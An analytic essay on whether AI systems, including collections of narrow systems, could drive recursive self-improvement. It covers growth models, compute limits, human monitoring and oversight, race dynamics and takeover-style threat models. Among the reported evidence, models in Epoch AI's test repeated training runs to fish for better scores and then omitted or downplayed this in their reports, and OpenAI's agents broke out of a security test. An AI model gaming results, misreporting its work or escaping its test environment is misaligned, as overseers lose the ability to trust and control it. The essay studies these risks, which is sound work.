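AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs, has already improved how AI is produced. It starts with a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini language models propose changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores the new programs, and the models use the results to write the next set. Google DeepMind (2025) said that this reliance on automatic scoring makes AlphaEvolve most helpful in fields where progress can be clearly measured, such as mathematics and computer science.

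Google Cloud reports three uses in Google's own operations:

- A better way of scheduling work in data centres recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.
- A 23% speed-up of one important piece of Gemini's code, known as a kernel, cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- More efficient designs accelerated work on Google's next generation of AI chips, called TPUs.

According to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*, the 23% figure applies to matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that dominates AI training. In a 2026 update from Google DeepMind, its chief scientist Jeff Dean described the chip work as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The update also reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement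 than Google's.

The Gemini result is a feedback loop, since AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini and shortened Gemini's training, but the loop is weak. A 1% saving takes one day off a hundred-day training run, and halving the time would take about 69 such savings in succession. The two percentages also imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, so even a kernel that took no time to run would have saved no more than that.

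AlphaEvolve is also far from meeting the closure condition. It writes code and scores it, but people choose the problem and decide how to measure success. General language models supply its ideas, so it is narrow only in the sense that its job is bounded.

### The growth condition

Whether such improvements add up to an explosion depends on how much each one helps researchers find the next. Economists have a standard equation for this, which they developed to study technological progress in general:

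g = c R^λ A^(−β)

- A is AI research ability.
- R is research effort, which can be thought of as the number of researchers.
- g is the growth rate of A, or its proportional increase per year.
- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling R doubles g. If it is lower, extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find as A rises.

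If a fixed number of people do the research, R stays constant and progress slows. With β = 0.4, the growth rate falls by about 24% every time A doubles. An industry can offset this by hiring more researchers, but the supply of people is limited.

If AI does all the research, effort can grow with ability. If R equals A, then g = c A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates and leads to an explosion only if λ exceeds β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, each doubling of A raises g by about 7% (a factor of 2^0.1). After ten doublings, A is about a thousand times higher and the growth rate has doubled. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, each doubling lowers g by about 13% (a factor of 2^(−0.2)), and after ten doublings the growth rate is a quarter of what it was.

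Setting R equal to A is easiest to justify if A measures efficiency, because halving the computation that each automated researcher needs doubles the number that can run on the same chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million such researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, that OpenAI can generate per day by the roughly 500,000 that AI agents used on research tasks of up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than current ones.

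Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this an efficiency explosion because it produces more AI labour without making any system more intelligent. He regards it as a lower bound, since the systems could also work on increasing their intelligence. It is also the kind of explosion that best fits a collection of narrow systems, because they could become cheaper to run and more numerous, and progress could accelerate, without any of them becoming more general.

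### What the estimates show

Researchers usually combine the two exponents in the ratio r = λ/β. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval excludes values below 1, which would mean a slowdown.

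Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculated what would happen if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. Each doubling of software quality would raise the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling would take 76% as long. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start after about 17 months.

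The value of λ in this calculation is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, whereas the standard assumption, according to Ord, is that λ is at most 1. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how quickly. Halving both exponents would leave r unchanged, but a tenfold acceleration would then take about 32 months.

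The historical data are also hard to interpret. Computing power grew rapidly while researchers made the software improvements, and some of those improvements work well only at large scale. Some of the gains counted as software progress may therefore have depended on more chips, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value of r could be higher. Ho and Whitfill stress that their measures of research effort and results are very imperfect.

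Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself today, when people still do part of the work. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 models differ by one point. Anthropic engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point. The engineers probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure is likely lower.

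The two results are compatible, because the loop may be too weak to sustain an acceleration now but strong enough once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### Limits of computing power

Millions of automated researchers would still need computing power for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and that experiments took the rest. If every promising idea needs a large trial run, a thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them.

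How much a shortage of computing power would limit research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is high, researchers can make up for the shortage by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If it is close to 0, research needs thought and computing power in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs drivers and cars.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ with two models and got opposite results. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion. In the other, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, σ was about 0. They had limited data on wages and research computing, and could not determine which model was right.

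More efficient algorithms may not solve the problem. They reduce the compute needed for experiments, but also for full-sized training runs, so a company that can run twice as many trials can also train a model twice as large. If useful trials have to grow in proportion to the largest models, they must double in size too, and the company can run no more of them than before. A better solution would be to learn more from small experiments. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might extend this to other properties.

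A company could also use the money its improved AI earns to buy more chips, or use the AI to design better ones. Both add to the feedback loop, but more slowly than software does. I think limited computing power is the strongest objection to an explosion driven by software alone, but the available data cannot settle whether the objection is right.

### Experiments that take real time

Some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. A large training run can last three months or more, and researchers often have to see one result before they can design the next experiment.

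In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If this continued, each round could be shorter than the last. Developers can also keep improving an existing model through further training instead of starting from scratch.

Ord shows how strongly the growth of A depends on the length of a round, which he calls the generation time. If each round takes three months and doubles A, then A grows sixteenfold every year, which is fast but steady. If successive three-month rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 8 and 16, growth accelerates, but A is still finite at every date. In the most extreme models, A reaches infinity at a definite time, which is possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter. For example, an endless series of rounds lasting 3 months, 1.5 months,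 0.75 months and so on would fit into half a year.

Ord argues that a real system's accelerating growth would probably end once developers could not shorten the rounds any further, and nobody expects it to reach infinity. The total improvement by then could be enormous or quite small.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. These estimates allow for substantial obstacles to progress.

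### Reed's objection

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated AI research would not quickly produce general superintelligence even if it overcame these limits. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks a data centre full of automated researchers would improve its test scores without gaining the same ability in the real world.

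Reed's argument starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they can practise. Programming is unusually easy to practise because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, referring to a website where programmers share code and a stage of start-up fundraising. Training an AI system on descriptions is like training a chess program on commentary without any games.

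Reed considers two ways around the shortage. AI systems might learn to get more from each example, but this doesn't help if there are no relevant examples. They might also practise in simulations, but then they couldn't tell whether the skills they learned worked in reality. Reed adds an argument he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that markets create information about what people want as people make choices. No simulator, however intelligent, could supply information that doesn't exist yet.

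Even in programming, tests can be misleading. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. He concludes that general superintelligence will require slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy.

Automated researchers could invent a better way of learning, then deploy a system that learns each new job as it works. Reed doubts that they could tell good methods from bad ones without a varied set of real problems to test them on. But Cunningham and colleagues think narrow progress could lead to more general ability in roughly this way, if a system optimising only its benchmark scores found a way to learn from very few examples while in use. One reader of Reed's essay made a related point about grokking, in which a network that has been training for a long time suddenly begins to generalise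 well. Nobody knows whether general skill at learning has a similar threshold.

Reed's objection is strongest against a data centre cut off from the economy. It is weaker against the collection of services that Drexler describes, because those services would already be teaching, translating and negotiating for customers. Developers could pool the services' experience, as they can with self-driving cars, which would supply much of the practice that Reed says is missing. A world that chose many commercial narrow systems over one superintelligence would therefore be unusually well placed to overcome this limit. Reed's argument is a good reason to expect self-improvement to be slower and visible to more people, but it doesn't show that the improvement would stop.

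### Whether narrow parts would yield only narrow gains

A collection of narrow systems can build a system much more general than any of its members. The kernel that AlphaEvolve improved does one kind of arithmetic, but it helps train Gemini, a general model. Systems that only filter text, speed up code and score answers could together produce a general language model.

The breadth of the systems a collection produces depends more on the training data, and on the tests used to decide which changes to keep, than on the breadth of the research systems in the collection. A collection with only protein sequences and a test of structure prediction would produce better protein models, however fast it ran. If it had text on every subject and tests covering the same range, it would produce broad systems. Using narrow research systems therefore does not keep their products narrow, although using narrow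 data and tests might.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a narrow ability, which improves algorithms, from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ability has to be part of the self-improvement loop. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while the broad abilities grew at their usual pace, for example because they needed scarce data. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything, and they expect the largest gains where computers can easily check the results.

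Recent achievements fit that expectation. *From AGI to ASI* mentions hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checkable proofs, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In both cases, software could check much of the work. Software can also check whether many attacks on computer systems have worked, so narrow gains could still be harmful.

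The loop might also stall if AI could improve only part of the research. Suppose that building a model involves two processes, each costing 50. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from 100 to 55. However much cheaper that process becomes, the total can't fall below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI learns to improve the other process. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A kernel that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

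A collection that met the closure condition could build a specialist for whichever process was limiting its improvement. Success would depend on whether the specialist could get suitable data and a reliable test. Both are much harder to get for judging whether a new model design deserves a months-long training run than for speeding up a kernel, so that judgment is one of the most likely places for the loop to stall.

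### What AI researchers expect

Researchers disagree more about explosive growth than about whether AI can help to improve itself. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

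Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants worried that it would amplify other dangers. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. They mentioned limits on computing power in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that AI could easily generate ideas and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad.

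The clearest split was between company researchers, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, and academics, who more often expected major obstacles that would require new concepts. Participants' explanations for the split give some reason to doubt both groups. Company researchers see rapid progress at first hand, but their employers attract believers in AI and have to impress investors. Academics have seen earlier promises about AI fail, but some said that discussing an intelligence explosion could damage a researcher's reputation.

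The sample cannot show how common these opinions are among AI researchers. Field and colleagues looked for people who had worked on related subjects and asked participants to recommend others, so people who took the idea seriously were probably more likely to be included. One researcher sorted the answers into themes, and no second person checked that the sorting was consistent.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a forecasting study from the same period whose participants were more cautious about timing. The research group METR asked them for the probability that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Both groups answered before the coding agents of 2026 took over much of the programming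 at AI companies.

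## Taking people out of AI research

The closure condition concerns what a collection of AI systems could do without people, not whether people actually leave. A company might keep researchers it no longer needs, or remove some it still needs. Much depends on what those researchers do and how long the work has to wait for them.

### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Drexler divides human involvement in research into participation, guidance and monitoring. People who participate carry out steps inside the research loop, so the next step may have to wait for them. People who guide the research set its objectives and judge its results. People who monitor it watch the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of finished components, so they can intervene if something looks dangerous.

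Suppose a collection of AI systems proposes, codes and tests one change to a training method every hour. A researcher who has to approve each change before the next one starts is a participant. If the researcher gives approval only once a day, the systems complete one change a day instead of 24. A director who reads a monthly summary and asks for cheaper models is guiding the work, and a safety team that notices the systems collecting data on software vulnerabilities is monitoring it, but neither delays the next change.

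Drexler concludes that research can be fully automated without giving up the human roles that matter most for safety. Competition would push people out of participating directly, where they cause delay, but they can guide and monitor the research from outside the fast part of the loop. They could still participate wherever they improved the work.

This is more convincing for guidance than for monitoring, because monitoring is useful only if someone can act on it in time. If the safety team needs a day to examine one round, the loop will complete another 24 rounds before the team reaches a verdict. The team may then discover a problem long after it began, unless the systems wait for the verdict, which would make the team a participant in the loop.

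Drexler's distinction between basic research and applications offers a way to keep human review without slowing research. People could examine only the components that developers wanted to use outside the research, which would delay only the applications. But this review would come too late if the research affected the outside world first, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face's systems.

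### Whether people could understand what they monitor

Checking components at the exit also requires people who can tell dangerous ones from safe ones. Drexler does not specify what they would look for, but he expects experience and safety research to inform the rules.

Vincent Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how human approval could become meaningless if people no longer understood the self-improvement process but let it continue because the AI argued that it was safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail who knows only that a program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to fairly simple software on a familiar question, people would find it very hard to overrule a superhuman system's argument about an even more capable successor.

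In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions that would make recursive improvement acceptable. The proposed conditions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with human interests. Conitzer thinks they varied so much because the members were imagining different outcomes. AI might become far better at what it already does, such as hacking and proving theorems. It might also begin to run factories and build robots on its own, while still reasoning in terms that people could follow. Or it might understand the world so differently that people could not give it useful feedback even if it asked, just as a dog could not advise its owner on which country to move to.

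Monitoring could work in the first two cases but not in the last, and Conitzer does not know how anyone would show which case to expect. Even if humans can eventually understand anything, as some people believe, they may take too long to keep up with a loop that completes a round every hour.

Drexler would use AI critics to help the monitors. The critics could look for goals and mechanisms in a new system that might lead to harmful plans, then warn people about them. Conitzer sees a problem if people automate all of this work. Creating the AI that took it over would be their last contribution to alignment, and they would have to get it right without a clear idea of the dangers. That is a good argument against leaving everything to the critics, but not against using them while people can still check samples of their work.

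Companies could measure whether oversight is keeping pace with automated research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that most existing data come from tests of AI ability, which may reveal little about this, and they propose metrics to fill the gap. A company might, for example, plant errors in automated research and record how many its reviewers catch. If the proportion caught fell while the research sped up, the monitoring would be failing even though people were still assigned to it.

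### What the last human step costs

Engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole job becomes when they speed up only part of it. If people take a share h of the time in a research project, and AI does the rest s times as fast as before, the project becomes faster by a factor of:

1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

| Share of the original time that people take (h) | Overall speed-up if s = 100 | Overall speed-up if s = 1,000 |
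|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 |
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 |

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, including 10 days of human decisions. If AI does the other 90 days of work a hundred times as fast, the whole project takes 10.9 days. Human decisions now take 92% of the time, up from 10%. Managers looking for the cause of delays would find it almost entirely in the steps that people still did.

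The speed gained by removing the last people also grows as AI gets faster. Handing the last 1% of the work to AI doubles the overall speed if s is 100, but multiplies it by eleven if s is 1,000. A company might therefore see little reason to remove its reviewers at first and a very strong one a year later, even if the reviewers worked as before.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies similar reasoning to the amount of code that Anthropic produces. Suppose half of researchers' time goes to work other than coding, and no amount of extra code can replace that work. Even if coding became instantaneous, researchers could only move their coding time to the other work, so useful code output could at most double. If output rose by more than that, the other work took less than half the time, AI had sped it up too, or some of the extra code was of little use. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree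 with his assumptions.

Companies have less incentive to remove people from AI research when other delays also slow it down. Suppose that experiments that cannot be shortened take 20% of the original time, people take 1%, and AI does the rest a hundred times as fast. The overall speed-up is about 4.6, and removing the people raises it only to 4.8. If limited computing power slows automated research as much as some economists expect, companies will gain less from removing the last reviewers.

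Keeping people involved can also save more time than it takes. With s = 100, removing the last 1% of human work raises the speed-up from 50 to 100. But if half of all projects then failed and had to start again, the average project would take twice as long, cancelling the gain. A company that wants to win a race has good reason to keep reviewers who catch such mistakes, but much less reason to keep those who catch dangers that would mostly harm other people.

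Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that companies have major incentives to take people out of AI research, because the first to automate it could gain a decisive advantage. According to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 23*, Anthropic says it is on track to fully automate its research as soon as early 2027, and OpenAI expects to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

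### The executive who can't improve on the advice

Richard Ngo expects the same pressure to reach the top of a company. *Comments on CAIS* tells the story of a chief executive who can no longer improve on AI services. The same applies to a research director who sets objectives for automated researchers. If the director's choices are no better than the ones the systems would make, the research no longer needs people to guide it, just as it no longer needs them to carry it out.

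Drexler replies that competition gives companies and governments little reason to hand over strategic decisions. He accepts that AI will take over tactical decisions where speed is critical, such as guiding missiles and trading shares. Strategy is different because quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader in a hurry could scan a short list of good options and choose by instinct. Leaders can also approve a strategy in advance that allows for very fast action. The United States, for example, has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy includes a swift counterstrike.

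Ngo asks what the executive adds, while Drexler asks what anyone gains by removing the executive. Both could be right, because an executive might add nothing yet take up only an hour of the company's time every three months. Competition might leave such a ceremonial figure in place for years, which would be enough to keep a person legally in charge and able to refuse a terrible plan.

The argument is weaker inside a research loop. A company that sells cars can decide its strategy every three months because its customers, factories and competitors change slowly. If AI makes research a hundred times as fast, three months of results arrive in under a day, and the director may face a strategic choice every day. Approving strategies in advance would help only in situations that somebody foresaw.

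Drexler also assumes that the AI offers honest options. An adviser trained to produce good results can score better by getting clients to take its advice, and may distort the risks to persuade them. Drexler suggests training it to find the advice that would work best if the client took it. Suppose plan A is worth 10 and the client has a 30% chance of accepting it, while plan B is worth 6 and has a 90% chance of being accepted. An adviser that maximises expected results recommends B, since 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and 0.3 × 10 = 3, and can do better still by manipulating the client into accepting. Drexler's adviser compares only 10 with 6, so it recommends A, and persuasion would not improve its score.

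This removes one reason for manipulation, but Drexler admits that competition could create another. If developers succeed by selling more advice, the market may favour advisers that tell clients what they want to hear. Whoever draws up the list of options also has considerable power over the decision, as the chair did in the hospital vote.

Drexler expects senior leaders to keep their authority unless someone forcibly removes them, perhaps because more powerful people have lost trust in them. But Ngo's story is about forced removal. A board or a group of shareholders can decide that the company would earn more without an executive, even if the executive doesn't want to resign. Drexler's reply is therefore strongest for people nobody else can dismiss, such as a founder with a majority of the votes, and weakest for ordinary managers.

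### Losing control although no system seeks it

Once many companies have replaced their managers with AI, people could lose control of the economy. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch imagines how this could happen. Companies adopt AI tools to help managers make decisions, and the tools gradually take over the managers' jobs. The most automated companies outcompete the rest and trade more and more with one another. They form what Critch calls a production web, which becomes too fast and complicated for people to follow or regulate. Eventually it uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

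No company in the story wants this to happen. If one stopped, another would take over its business, so replacing or correcting a single system would change very little. The story doesn't require a general agent either. One service could manage staff, another buy materials and a third arrange transport, each with a bounded job of the kind Drexler recommends.

Critch's ending is hard to believe if owners and governments can still intervene, since they need water and oxygen too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains how they might lose that ability. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them do so.

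If people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in another. For example, companies that no longer depend on human workers could use their profits to influence governments, and governments that no longer depend on human taxpayers might be less inclined to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence this way, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived and no AI system ever tried to seize power.

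Their argument also applies to AI research, and counts against treating participation as optional. A researcher who does essential work can refuse to do it, while a monitor can only report a problem and hope that someone responds. If a company moved all its researchers from participation to monitoring, it might employ just as many people to oversee its AI, but they could no longer stop the work by walking out.

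Neither account has been tested by experiment, and each depends on a long series of failures. Governments could instead tax automated companies and distribute the proceeds, and voters could demand this while their votes still counted. The accounts are more useful as descriptions of how people could lose control than as predictions that they will. They are especially relevant to collections of narrow systems because the danger they describe comes from the relations between systems, so testing the safety of each system separately would miss it.

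### Starting when a rival might start

A company that believes recursive improvement is dangerous may still start it because it fears a rival will start first. Conitzer analyses this choice as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each player decides whether to start the process. Starting it brings that player a benefit of 1 and the other player nothing, but both suffer the full expected damage, r.

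If both players start and the risks add up, each gets a benefit of 1 and damage of 2r, for a total of 1 − 2r. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0. At the opposite extreme, the two processes might share one risk, because either all such processes would be disastrous or none would. A second process would then add no damage, and each player would get 1 − r if both started.

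| Risks | Damage (r) | Both start | Only one starts: starter, other | Neither starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up | 1/4 | 1/2 each | 3/4, −1/4 | 0 each | Both start and gain |
| Add up | 3/4 | −1/2 each | 1/4, −3/4 | 0 each | Both start and lose |
| Add up | 3/2 | −2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | 0 each | Neither starts |
| Shared | 3/2 | −1/2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | 0 each | Each does what it expects the other to do |

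When the two players' risks add together, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other player does, so each player starts if r is below 1. But if both start, they end up better off than if neither had only when r is below 1/2. When r is between 1/2 and 1, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does best by starting but both would be better off if neither did. When r is above 1, even a selfish player would not start, whether or not the rival did, so a player can't justify starting by saying that someone else will do it anyway.

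The excuse makes more sense when the risks are shared. If the rival has already started, the damage will happen regardless, and a player who joins in at least gets the benefit. With r = 3/2, it is therefore stable for both players to start and also stable for neither to start, although both players would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, and the players can reach the better result if each trusts the other to hold back.

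Conitzer illustrates the shared risk with two neighbours who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a single candle will burn it down, so a neighbour who expects the other to light one may as well light one too. Two people would be unlikely to start doing this today, but they might drift into it if they had always used tiny, harmless candles and the shops suddenly sold only huge ones. Conitzer suspects that AI companies may be in a similar position, because they are used to competing over less dangerous systems.

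He thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. Suppose a second process adds a fraction k of the damage done by the first. If the rival has started, a player gains by following whenever k × r is below 1. With r = 3/2, the second process must add less than two-thirds of the original damage. A player can therefore be tempted to follow a rival even if the risks aren't completely shared.

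The game assumes that both players know r and agree on it, but AI companies do neither. If the risks are shared, a company that believes r is 1/4 will start, and a rival that believes r is 3/2 will then do better by starting too. The most optimistic company would therefore begin the process, even if every other company thought its estimate was wrong.

Starting is also less definite than pressing a button, as Conitzer acknowledges. Companies automate research one task at a time, and some attempts at recursive improvement will go nowhere. Governments could define a line that companies must not cross, which would make the choice clearer and promises to hold back easier to check. Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Such an effort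 would need penalties for anyone who broke the agreement if companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but reliable information about what rivals were doing might be enough if they are in a Stag Hunt.

### How far companies have removed people by late 2026

Leading companies gave different accounts of their progress in late 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some of the research, but people remained involved.

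On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing abilities, which seemed to contradict the October report. But according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the term covered AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug newer systems. Such help can be important without removing the scientists or greatly changing the overall rate of progress.

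METR found stronger evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

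METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

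If 80% of the acceleration came from AI, then AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That speed-up doesn't show how much of the research still needs people. By Amdahl's law, it could come from doubling the speed of 84% of the work, or from making 42% of it instantaneous and leaving the rest unchanged. The index is also only a rough guide to the speed of research, because it measures models' performance on well-specified tasks.

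The acceleration may already have reached a level that Anthropic set as a warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the later assessment, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

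OpenAI's figures suggest that agents can handle many research tasks but not whole projects. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company reported in November that agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. If a project consisted of five consecutive tasks, and an agent had an independent 46% chance of completing each one, it would complete all five only about 2% of the time. A person who could spot a failure and restart that task would make the agent far more useful, which fits OpenAI's statement that people are still central.

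*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of whether AI can replace researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

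Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of the human technique's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time and counted only the gain achieved within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Newer models that had probably encountered the paper in training did not match its result, and neither did Fable 5, even when the researchers gave it the text. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

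Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which can happen even if the method is useless. If scores are normally distributed around the same average, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above it. Fable 5 wrote during the work that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final report, and Sol left its own out.

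This makes it harder to monitor automated research by reading summaries. The Epoch AI researchers found the problem because they examined the models' work in detail, on a single task with a known answer. A company running thousands of such projects could not examine each one as closely.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, which are too few to estimate a success rate. It argues that AI research benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers, so success on them is weak evidence that agents could handle open-ended research.

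Full automation depends on the tasks that AI does worst, so an average across tasks can be misleading. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists over sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. If AI fully automated all but one of sixty equally long tasks, the average rating would be very high, but people would still spend one-sixtieth of the original time on the remaining task. Even if AI did the automated tasks 1,000 times faster (s = 1,000), the overall speed-up would be only about 57.

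These tests and company figures concern general models, sometimes working in teams, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether a collection of narrow systems could do without people. Specialised systems might match general models at running experiments or speeding up code, where software can check the result. They would probably have more trouble choosing a promising question or recognising a worthless answer, because both require knowledge of the whole project. A company that used only narrow systems might therefore need people for longer, but it would have a strong reason to replace the last of those people with a general model.

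## When specialised systems would beat general ones

Drexler sees little practical reason to build a general system, and he titled a chapter of his report "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He argues that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that specialised services could do all of it.

No single service needs every competence. A system that drives a car doesn't need to prove theorems. When customers want something new, the service that builds services can supply it. Combining every competence in one agent would take extra work, and he finds the rewards "difficult to see". He expects scientific curiosity and old ambitions to lead some people to try it anyway, but he thinks that commercial and military competition, which are stronger motives, don't require it.

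Wei Dai pointed out an exception. Someone hoping to take over the world before others could prepare would have a compelling motive to build a general agent, whatever customers would pay. Rohin Shah suspected that Drexler would reply that such an agent would be little more capable than the services everyone else already had. Leaving aside what customers would pay for autonomy, both this reply and the chapter's title depend on the claim that a general system would not do the same jobs much better or more cheaply.

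### How large the bundles are

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a response to Drexler's report, the economist Robin Hanson treats the choice between specialised and general systems as a question about "lumps", sets of tasks that would cost much more to do separately than together. Transcribing a court hearing and summarising it probably belong in one lump, because both require knowledge of legal language and of who is speaking. Playing chess and predicting how proteins fold probably don't. Many specialised services would be more efficient if most lumps are small, while a general system would be more efficient if one lump contains nearly every task.

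Hanson noticed that Drexler and his critics agreed on a good deal, including that people could see and control the connections between services more easily than the services' internal workings. But the critics expected efficiency to produce much larger services, large enough to be frightening if one of them had the wrong values.

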